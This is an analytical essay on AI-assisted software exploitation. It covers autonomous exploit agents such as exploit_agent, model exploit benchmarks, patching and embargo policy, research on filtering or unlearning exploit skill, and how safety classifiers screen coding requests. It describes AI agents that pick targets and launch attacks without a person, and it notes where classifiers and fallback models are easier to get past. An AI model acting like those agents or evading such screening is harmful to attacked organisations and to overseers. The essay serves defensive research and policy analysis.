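In November 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attackers were moving from simple prompting to autonomous teams of agents. The group had found one such system, exploit_agent, on a server its operators had left exposed. As Faisal describes it, exploit_agent watched popular web applications for security updates, compared the code before and after each one, worked out what the fix had repaired, then wrote and launched an exploit. No person took part at any step. This is the closest real-world parallel yet to the laboratory experiments.

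Google had the system to examine, along with a sample of its work on a WordPress plug-in, but it is unclear how often the system succeeded. The server held data stolen from victims, so the operators had certainly broken into something, but it also held scripts for more ordinary break-ins, which could have produced the data. Some settings files were in Russian, though Google does not attribute the system to any group or country. Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response* points out that exploit_agent automates old techniques and needs no skilled person to craft each attack. Google notes that such systems are fast but noisy, which gives defenders a chance to spot them.

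The patch may make this degree of autonomy possible. As of September, Google had not seen an AI system exploit a zero-day against live targets entirely by itself, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

Other autonomous campaigns have had less success. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a recovered log in which an agent, after a single human prompt, chose its own targets and launched exploits for known flaws. Ordinary, careful configuration of the targets stopped it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker whose DeepSeek agent also found targets and started attacks without help, but the attacker did the confirmed damage by hand. The two accounts are similar enough that they may describe the same campaign.

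Attackers may have needed no AI of their own to exploit the WordPress flaws of July 2026, because anyone could copy the exploit code once it was public. WordPress released the fix on Friday 17 July, and outsiders built exploits before the discoverers had published their account of the flaws. Field Effect reports that exploit code was public within hours of the fix. By the following Tuesday, several sources had seen attacks spreading across the internet. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*, reports that AI helped to find the flaw and to weaponise it.

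Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reports the shortest interval. Within about ten minutes of sharing a security fix for discussion, he saw requests to his website that tested for the same kind of flaw. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes him as saying that handling such a fix normally takes a few days, and that a release within a week or two is reasonable. Madhavapeddy infers that automated systems are monitoring public code.

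He may be right, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Most public websites receive a steady stream of automated probes for common kinds of flaw, and some would have arrived in those ten minutes anyway. A count of similar requests from the days before would help settle the question. Even if somebody's software was monitoring the code, it didn't need a language model, since a simple script could detect a new fix and send a standard set of requests.

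PaperCut, WordPress and the targets of exploit_agent are all web software, and none of these attacks required taking control of a program's memory, which is slow work. In the experiments on Firefox and Windows, the best models stood out from the rest in their ability to do that work. The attacks seen so far show that AI can help attackers exploit the easier kind of n-day. Attacks like the browser exploits that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3 may be happening unnoticed, but these cases are not evidence that they are.

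### Why "time to exploit" misleads

Security companies often summarise the danger in one number, the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when it is exploited. The cases above show that this number can mean many different things.

| Case | Interval | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days | From the patch to a worldwide attack with a stolen exploit |
| Citrix Bleed, 2023 | About two weeks | From the patch to a public exploit, though attacks had started earlier |
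| WordPress, July 2026 | Four days | From the fix to reports of widespread attacks |
| PaperCut, August 2026 | Four days | From the advisory to one attacker's first break-in, though others had struck before the patch |
| Madhavapeddy's website, August 2026 | About ten minutes | From sharing a proposed fix to the first probes |

Averages can also mislead. Zafran, a security company, cites Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report as showing that the time to exploit fell from 63 days to a negative number in seven years. A reader's comment under Schneier's post gives the new figure as minus seven days, which sounds as if attackers now routinely exploit flaws a week before the patch.

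The number is negative because the average includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. If attackers exploit nine flaws 20 days after the patch and a tenth 250 days before it, the mean is (9 × 20 − 250) / 10, or minus seven days, even though administrators had almost three weeks to patch nine of the ten flaws. The average doesn't show that faster patching would prevent attacks on those nine but not the early attacks on the tenth.

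GreyNoise cites the research company VulnCheck, which found that 28.96% of the flaws it listed as exploited in 2025 had come under attack on or before the day they were published. The other 71% were exploited later, so a prompt update could have helped.

Both statistics leave out flaws that nobody exploited, which are the majority. They also make exploitation in recent years look faster than it was. A flaw patched in October 2026 and first exploited in 2027 isn't in the data yet, so the October flaws already included are all ones that were exploited quickly. Google acknowledges that its own count of zero-days may similarly change as people discover past incidents, and that the count relies partly on outside reports it cannot confirm.

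AI can explain only part of the fall that Mandiant measured, which began years before any language model could write an exploit. Even Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could not exploit any of the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied. Zafran nevertheless credits AI with closing the window between disclosure and exploitation "for good".

The figures for 2026 are more suggestive. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Faisal, Google counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. Disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. But if both grew by about the same factor, attackers were exploiting roughly the same share of disclosed flaws as before,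 and there were more flaws to exploit. VulnCheck found a 563% increase in disclosed Chrome vulnerabilities and suspects that AI discovery tools are the cause, though this is unconfirmed. More known flaws are dangerous in themselves because administrators have more patches to install, but the increase doesn't show that attackers need less time to exploit each one.

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell protection. Such companies can choose among several true numbers, and they tend to put the most alarming one in the headline. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings together with a Google defence product, and GreyNoise cites the negative average on a page that promotes its own early-warning report. This is a reason to prefer detailed records, such as GreyNoise's timeline of the PaperCut campaign,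 to headline averages.

### Faster and quieter releases

Software makers can't stop attackers from reading a fix, so they mostly try to shorten the time in which attackers can use what they learn from it. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and Chrome now ships updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since GLM-5.3 built its exploits in less than two days. If fixes become public at random times during the week and go out with the next release, users wait three and a half days on average, and longer if a fix first goes through a test version. Shipping sooner leaves less time for testing, so more faulty updates will reach users. People also have to restart their browsers more often, and many put it off.

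Ament and colleagues therefore also advise developers to keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. This removes the attackers' head start for as long as the secret holds. But it also prevents outsiders from reviewing or testing an open-source project's fix, so a mistake in it is more likely to survive until release. Secrecy also doesn't protect people who are slow to install the update, since attackers can read the fix on the day it ships.

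Third, Ament and colleagues suggest not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. An attacker who reads one fix then has only part of an attack. But this leaves at least one known flaw open for longer, and somebody else may find it in the meantime. Separating the fixes would not always help, since GLM-5.3 supplied a missing part of its Firefox attack by finding an unpublished flaw.

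Mozilla has mostly stopped withholding the tests that accompany a fix, since AI tools often don't need them. Withholding a test also meant that developers could reintroduce the bug without noticing, and that somebody had to remember to add the test later.

### Shorter secrets and forced updates

Long embargoes look riskier for the same reason. When researchers report a flaw privately, they usually agree to an embargo, which means keeping the flaw secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. A long embargo is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw and nobody leaks a hint, and both conditions now look less likely to hold. Two people reported the remaining Linux flaw after Copy Fail within nine hours of each other, and Madhavapeddy's agents found an exploit from a rough idea of what a bug was about. Willison concludes from this that existing open-source embargo practices no longer work.

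A shorter embargo, the obvious response, gives volunteers less time to find the cause, and rushed fixes are more likely to be incomplete. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposes that projects develop fixes privately and ship continuously, with hosting networks filtering out attacks in the meantime.

Even a perfectly timed release doesn't protect a machine until it is installed. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates across an organisation, as an example of fairly quick patching. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. They argue that monthly releases and rollouts lasting weeks were designed for a time when experts needed weeks to write an exploit.

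Microsoft could force updates sooner, but that would not necessarily be safer, because a gradual rollout limits the damage from a faulty update. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals and airlines lost more to that update than they lose to most attacks. Microsoft can apply some patches without a restart, which removes one reason for delay, but it still has to find out whether those patches break anything.

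An organisation that can't install every patch at once needs to know which to install first. Microsoft's exploitability ratings are meant to help, but Xiao and colleagues think they may have to change as stronger models become widely available, since Mythos Preview could trigger most of the Windows flaws that Microsoft considered unlikely targets. Higher ratings would warn more people, but they would be less useful for setting priorities, because administrators couldn't tell where to start if nearly every flaw were rated urgent.

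### Systems that cannot update quickly

Owners of some systems can't follow the advice to patch faster. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and small internet-connected appliances. A factory may allow changes only during fixed maintenance periods. The owner of a medical device may have to wait for the manufacturer, because nobody else can change its built-in software. Some operators have promised their customers uninterrupted service. N-days have historically done most of their harm to systems that are slow or difficult to patch, and as exploits become easier to develop, it becomes worthwhile to attack systems that used to be too obscure.

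The PaperCut victims ran the software on their own servers, so somebody at each school or company had to notice the advisory and install the patch. They had one full working day between the advisory and the weekend, and the attacker began work on the Monday. Faisal reports that Google now considers about 24 hours a realistic limit for patching systems that face the internet. A large company with staff on call could perhaps meet that limit, but a school with one technician probably could not.

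Organisations that can't patch in time can put a filter in front of the vulnerable system or disconnect it until it is patched. A filter run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped the PaperCut attacker in at least one case. But filters can also block legitimate requests, and they stop only the attacks their makers have anticipated. Many schools could disconnect a print server and go without printing for a day, but a hospital can't disconnect a patient monitor so easily.

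In the longer term, Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws than race to patch them. They recommend moving critical components to memory-safe languages such as Rust and adding protections that make whole classes of exploit impossible. This is probably the best advice for browsers and operating systems, though rewriting old code takes years and the new code has its own bugs. The advice would have done little for the victims of the largest attacks described here, because PaperCut's server is written in Java and WordPress mostly in PHP, languages that already prevent ordinary memory errors.

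## Whether training can separate repair from exploit writing

Quicker updates and safer languages protect the software that attackers target. Companies that build coding assistants could also try to train a model that repairs flaws well but exploits them badly. Their success would depend on how closely the two skills are linked.

One hypothesis is that repair and exploitation draw on the same understanding of code. A model that can trace how a 24-character message ends up in a 20-character buffer can use that knowledge to add a length check or to plan an attack, so the two abilities should improve together. The other hypothesis is that writing an exploit also takes skills that repair never uses, such as arranging a program's memory or escaping a sandbox. If so, a developer could leave those skills out of training, or remove them later, without making the model much worse at repair.

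Even if the second hypothesis is right, it helps only with flaws that take extra work to exploit, and a missing permission check takes almost none.

### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's position in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, when the company announced the model in April. They wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. The skills had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at patching. This explanation is the first hypothesis, and it comes from people who know how the model was made.

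The scores they gave alongside this statement measure crashes and exploits, not patches, so they show a steep rise in exploitation but not whether repair improved with it. The older Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a test on open-source software, Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview took control of ten.

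A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A model can therefore be useful for repair while being nearly useless for writing exploits. Supporters of the first hypothesis can reply that this gap was temporary. If exploits are harder to write than patches, a model improving at both will become good at patches first.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post whose author calls it highly speculative and claims no inside information, doubts Anthropic's account. The author suspects that Anthropic directly trained Mythos Preview to carry out attacks, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Attacks suit this method because there is plenty of software to practise on and success is easy to check. The author also argues that making a model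 larger tends to improve it modestly at everything, whereas a sudden jump in one skill usually comes from practising that skill.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides some independent evidence of such a jump. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of three to 13 months. It could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws. Companies with access to the model reported far more vulnerabilities than before, but they were also spending far more on the search. On curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

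A jump in exploitation without a matching jump in discovery would support the second hypothesis, and perhaps the blogger's suspicion. But Epoch AI notes that existing tests of discovery are too easy to separate the best models, so a jump in discovery could have gone undetected. Discovery is also only part of repair, so a model might become much better at finding flaws without writing better patches.

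### The attempt to hold back Claude Opus 4.7

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and said it had tried to keep the two kinds of skill apart. Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* quotes the company as saying it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Anthropic also advertised marked gains in advanced software engineering. Bathgate could not remember another developer deliberately weakening one of its leading models.

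The effect of this experiment is hard to find in published scores. Opus 4.7 never escaped the sandbox on ExploitBench, but neither did most other public models, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic had reduced the model's ability to write exploits.

One result suggests that any reduction was incomplete. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They used 12 exploits reported since the start of 2026, gave each model eight attempts at each, and ran everything in simulation. Only Mythos Preview exploited all the contracts, and only it and Opus 4.7 exploited one called Truebit. A single contract is weak evidence, and Opus 4.7 might have done better without Anthropic's intervention.

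Measuring the reduction would require comparing the repair and exploitation skills of Opus 4.7 with those of a version trained the same way but without the reduction. No such comparison appears to have been published.

### Claude Opus 5 and the omission of cyber training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, states that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks, but does not describe an attempt to reduce its skill at them. The card attributes any such skill to general improvement. It compares Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a few trusted partners. The testers switched off the safeguards for these comparisons.

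| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: average share of capabilities reached | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits over all attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
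| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw in a fully patched program without any hints and get as far towards control as it can. In the Firefox test, the model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 found and makes five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash. It attacks the browser's JavaScript engine without the surrounding sandbox. The ExploitBench totals are larger than 41 because they include repeated successes on the same flaw. CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, simulates attacks with many stages.

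Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at developing exploits. According to SecurityWeek, the company says it created this gap deliberately by avoiding training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

The OSS-Fuzz figures support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The counts of complete exploits, 4 and 13, are small, though two equally good models would differ that much by chance at most about one time in 20. The similar crash rates, about 80% for both models, could also hide a difference in their ability to find flaws if the remaining fifth of the targets are very hard to crash.

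The Firefox result is based on many more successes, but it doesn't measure skill at finding vulnerabilities, because the model is given the crashes. To get partial credit, it has to control a register, one of the small stores of data inside the processor, which is already part of taking over the program. Opus 5 did this almost as often as Mythos 5 and fell behind only when it had to turn partial control into a full exploit. So if Anthropic hoped for a model that could do little more than produce a crash to test a patch, Opus 5 doesn't meet that goal.

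The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found an even smaller gap. It had early versions of Opus 5 attack simulated computer networks, and Anthropic reproduces its findings. Opus 5 completed an attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a similar network with basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not complete an attack on an industrial control system, which only Mythos Preview has done. The institute judged the three models similarly capable of attacking a small, weakly secured network once they were inside it.

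This finding is consistent with the Firefox scores. The institute builds its networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and an attacker can exploit many of these without the skill needed to take over a browser. The known attacks of 2026 also mostly used easier flaws, so a model's weakness at browser exploits would have protected few of the victims.

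ExploitGym gives a similarly mixed result. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours but fell behind when each had six. Each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so its score depends partly on how accurately it did so.

### Two readings of the same scores

Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 favours the first hypothesis. Anthropic improved the model's programming without deliberately teaching it to attack, and Opus 5 completed 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2 for Opus 4.8. The second hypothesis fits the comparison with Mythos 5 better, because Mythos 5 completes far more exploits than Opus 5 even though the two score similarly on many general tests and Opus 5 leads on some.

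However, the first hypothesis can also account for the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and the model has to get all of them right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 60% of its attempts (0.95^10). At 99% per step, it will complete about 90%. A four-point difference in general reliability becomes a 30-point difference on a long task. Nobody knows whether real exploits follow this pattern, but the example shows that a large gap in exploit scores doesn't require a separate skill.

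The second hypothesis can account for the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because a model can learn how to write exploits without any deliberate cyber training. Opus 5 learned from public web pages, which include many accounts of exploits, and from text generated by other models. If some of those models were good at attacks, Opus 5 may have learned some of their skill from that text. Leaving hacking exercises out of training is a much weaker measure than removing text about hacking from the training data.

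Comparing different models can't show whether training can separate repair from exploit writing, because the models differ in too many other ways. Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and has not claimed that the two had the same training apart from the cyber tasks. Anthropic also said in April that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack either. If that is also true of Mythos 5, the lack of such training can't explain why Opus 5 is worse at writing exploits, and a difference in general ability is the more likely cause.

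In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that these models match or exceed Mythos 5 across its cyber tests, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of them. The gap has therefore lasted, but the models compared again differ in general ability as well as in cyber skill, so the results do not make it easier to tell whether training can separate repair from exploit writing.

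No row of the table measures repair, which is the biggest problem for both readings. The security company Endor Labs did test Fable 5, running in Claude Code, on fixing vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. The model scored 59.8% on whether the software still worked and 19.0% on security. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model in two configurations, so the same underlying model appears to be excellent at exploitation and poor at repair.

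That would count against the first hypothesis, but the result may not reflect what the model can do. Fable 5's safeguards block some cybersecurity work and may have interfered with the repairs. The repair test also used different flaws and standards of success from Anthropic's exploit tests, so scores of 19% on repair and 88% on exploits don't mean that the model is more than four times better at attack.

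### Two models built on the same base

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 allow a cleaner comparison. Developers first train a base model on a large amount of text (pretraining), then teach it to carry out tasks (post-training). According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both models use the same base and every improvement came from post-training, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the results.

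GLM-5.3 scored 50% higher than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own coding test, and its exploit scores rose far more. According to the news site news.baeke.info (2026), the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the number of tasks completed on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai calls the cyber skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company had expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation.

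This is weaker support for the first hypothesis than it sounds, because Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 only on ordinary programming. Axios reports that the company also trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The surprise may have been that practice at finding flaws also improved exploitation, but even that is uncertain because some of the tasks may have rewarded exploits.

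If the improvement in finding flaws did spread to exploiting them, developers who train a model to find flaws so that it repairs code better would also get a better exploit writer. Leaving offensive exercises out of the training would not prevent this.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* predicted that others could bring existing open models to a similar level within a year by post-training them on attacks, and GLM-5.3 also partly bears this out. It came out within that year and closed more than half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, though it was still behind Mythos 5's score of 78.0%. This shows that post-training can quickly improve a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities, but not that Anthropic used the same method.

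### Leaving attack knowledge out of the training data

A developer can go further than omitting exercises and remove dangerous material before pretraining. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and accounts of how attackers operate from the training data. The developer also trained Beam to refuse certain requests. In tests that included CyScenarioBench challenges, Beam's ability to attack unaided was judged "competent but clearly bounded".

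Beam might have reached the same limit without the filter, and only a comparison with an unfiltered version of the same model could show how much the filter contributed. As described, the filter also targets attack material, not security fixes. A model trained on thousands of fixes can learn what flaws look like and what triggers them, even if its training data contains no exploits.

Academic researchers have made proper comparisons, but mostly in medicine and biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with and without medical text. They found that removing individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, did less harm to other skills than removing whole documents. With token filtering, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computing to reach a given level of medical ability. The effect grew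 with model size, which is encouraging for developers of large models.

Filtering also holds up fairly well when someone tries to restore the missing knowledge by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on chosen examples. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering held up in a model with 6.9 billion parameters after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got more resistance by both filtering the data and pushing the model away from medical text during pretraining. At one billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

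It is unclear how well these results carry over to exploits. Medical text is fairly easy to leave out because a model can write good code without knowing any medicine. But an account of an exploit usually also explains the flaw, and a model needs that explanation to repair the code. Filtering individual tokens might remove the attack and keep the explanation, but Rathi and Radford did not test this.

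Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) did include cybersecurity in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added several small modules to a model and trained it to store what it learned from each specialist subject mainly in a separate module for that subject. Switching off a module removed most of the model's knowledge of its subject, so one model could serve users with different permissions. They trained a version with 800 million parameters on web text, code and general research papers, plus separate collections on virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp.

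The method removed knowledge of the chosen subjects about as well as filtering did, and the model remained nearly as good at predicting general text and code. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens restored less of that knowledge than it did after ordinary unlearning, which mostly failed this test.

The method also coped better than filtering with missing labels, which matters because nobody can label every piece of exploit code on the web. Roland and colleagues scored each model by how much normal training it would take to predict the forbidden text equally well. When half the training data had no labels, filtered models predicted that text as well as a normal model after 85% of its training, while models with the modules did only as well as one after 60%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) suggests a possible reason. It tested a similar method on biology and found that unlabelled examples mostly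 changed the part of the model set aside for the forbidden subject.

However, this experiment separated cybersecurity from everything else, not exploitation from repair. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, which cover both defence and attack, so switching it off probably removes some of both. The researchers also measured only how well the model predicted text, not whether it could repair or exploit a program. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method.

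### Removing attack knowledge afterwards

Unlearning changes a trained model's parameters to remove selected knowledge. It takes far less compute than repeating the pretraining. Researchers usually measure how much knowledge was removed with *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 1,987 on cybersecurity.

These questions are a poor test of exploit writing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people who checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions judged 20 harmless, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. Guessing gives 25%, and the tested model started at 58%. If it lost every dangerous fact but still scored 58% on the harmless questions, its overall score would be (108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128, or about 30%. The more serious problem is that a model can answer every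 question correctly and still be unable to write an exploit, which takes hours of trial and error.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to separate closely related requests, such as checking a patch and building an attack. The method records a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while the model reads harmless requests. It then finds the main directions in which those numbers vary. The method multiplies every change to the model by P = I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are these directions. P turns any activity along the harmless directions into zero, so the change has no effect there.

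The mathematics works only if harmless requests leave enough directions free for the dangerous knowledge. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, an average of 8% of the available directions accounted for 95% of the variation among harmless requests. This is some evidence for the second hypothesis, since it suggests that handling harmless requests leaves most of a model's capacity free for other changes.

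The measured effects were uneven. One version of the method cut a small Qwen model's compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, but a Gemma model's only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Another version lowered scores on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 41.1% to 39.1% for Gemma and from 38.4% to 31.5% for a Granite model, though both had started fairly close to guessing. Accuracy on the matching harmless questions stayed at or above 99.6%, but answering a question about a patch is much easier than writing one that works. The mathematical guarantee also covers only activity similar to the sampled harmless requests, and a long repair job could easily go outside that range.

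Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, had less success with cybersecurity. They looked for parts of a small model that they could restrict for some users and not others. They chose the restrictions using half of the WMDP questions, then tested them on the other half. The effect shrank by at least half for biology and chemistry. For cybersecurity it reversed, so the restriction had removed nothing that carried over to new questions.

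Knowledge that unlearning seems to remove often comes back. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes models that gave uninformative answers after unlearning, then answered about as well as the originals after a little further training. The examples included cybersecurity questions. In Ronchetti's tests, an ordinary method lost half its effect within 30 steps of fine-tuning. The new method held for all 100 steps tried, but that is a much milder test than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

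*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the unlearning methods that look best before fine-tuning are often the ones it reverses most. Two of them had brought a model close to guessing on the forbidden questions, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 28 and 27 percentage points. A third method had damaged the model so badly that its general accuracy was only 26%. The same fine-tuning raised that to 55%, so some of the apparent recovery came from repairing a broken model rather than from restoring access to hidden knowledge.

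Unlearning can also damage a model's ability to do ordinary programming. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tested existing unlearning methods on copyrighted code. Afterwards, some models refused to write code, repeated the same fragment or produced code that broke the rules of the programming language. Small changes in a model's output that would hardly matter in an essay can break a program.

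*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) observes that researchers who work on unlearning for code usually check a model's remaining abilities with general tests such as HumanEval, which asks for short new functions. A model could pass those tests even if it had lost the ability to find the cause of a buffer overflow.

### An experiment that would decide

No published study appears to have removed cyber knowledge from a model and then measured both repair and exploitation. BountyBench measures both skills on the same systems, but its researchers tested models that still had this knowledge. *CyberDualEval* (2026) splits each of 430 tasks into explaining the flaw, producing a proof of concept and writing an exploit. Researchers could use it to see at which stage a change in training takes effect, but they would have to add a stage for repair.

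A decisive experiment would give four copies of one base model the same amount of post-training. One copy would train on repairing flaws, one on exploiting them, one on both, and one only on ordinary programming. The researchers would then test all four on the same new flaws.

Two comparisons would matter most. The first is between repair practice and ordinary programming practice. If repair practice improves exploitation much more, developers can't improve one skill without the other, as the first hypothesis predicts. If it doesn't, the second comparison is between the version that practised only repair and the version that practised both. If the repair-only version repairs just as well and exploits much worse, developers could leave out exploit practice. If it repairs worse, they would have to decide whether to accept the weaker repair.

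To test whether exploit skill can be removed, the researchers could train another version of the same base model on data with exploit material filtered out, or apply unlearning to the version that practised both. They should then fine-tune the resulting model on attacks and record how much training restores the skill. This may matter little for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but it matters a great deal for an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune.

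When scoring the model, the researchers should test its patches against attacks it has not seen, since many patches stop a known crash without repairing the flaw. They should report memory errors separately from missing permission checks, because an average could hide complete success on the first and complete failure on the second. They should also repeat the training several times, since two runs with the same setup can give different results.

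The model would also have to be able to write exploits before researchers tried to remove that skill. Most of the academic experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which probably could not exploit a modern browser to begin with. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 gained no control inside the sandbox on ExploitBench. Experiments on small models can show that a method removes facts, but they can't show that it removes a skill the models never had.

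Only the large AI companies, and outsiders with enough computing power to retrain an open-weight model like GLM-5.3, could test whether training can separate repair from exploit writing. Anthropic may already have part of the answer, because a company that experiments with reducing a skill during training would normally keep a version of the model with that skill intact for comparison.

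## How coding assistants screen security requests

A developer that can't remove exploit skill from a model can still control which requests the model answers. Anthropic does this with *safety classifiers*, separate AI systems that monitor each conversation and block or reroute requests they classify as dangerous.

Models also learn in training to refuse some requests, but this is a weaker barrier. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as a coding and computer agent with the outside safeguards switched off. It helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often, and a more willing model leaves more for the classifiers to catch.

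### Two checks on every conversation

While a language model reads a request and writes its answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small program trained to recognise patterns in those numbers. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic to the model. If the probe flags an exchange, a second language model examines it, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

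A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds little computation, whereas running a second language model over every conversation would add a lot. The second model therefore reviews only the requests that the probe flags. It can clear a legitimate request flagged by mistake, but it never examines a malicious request that the probe missed, so the probe has to flag requests even when the evidence of malice is weak.

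Anthropic trained the classifiers on exchanges that broke its rules, then repeatedly added new attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they can enable large-scale abuse.

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory, search results and connected tools. A developer can therefore trigger a block without mentioning security, for example by asking an assistant to tidy up a project without knowing that one of its folders contains an old test for a security flaw.

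In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request to Opus 5 goes by default to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Customers who connect their own software to the model can choose the same fallback. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. According to Anthropic's help pages, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. One mistaken flag during a long repair job can therefore leave the rest of the work to the weaker model.

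Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems and may also block the request, but they are easier to get past than the newer ones. SC Media reports a test in which an automated attacker succeeded in 56.6% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5. Most of the test's tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. Rerouting protects people mainly because Opus 4.8 is much worse than Opus 5 at writing exploits.

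### Four categories of request

In a July 2026 post about Fable 5, Anthropic sorted security requests into four categories.

*Prohibited use* covers work that offers far more to attackers than to defenders, such as writing ransomware, sabotaging a power supply or hiding from security software. Defenders regularly do some of these things, for example to test whether an alarm works, but Anthropic prohibits them because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks.

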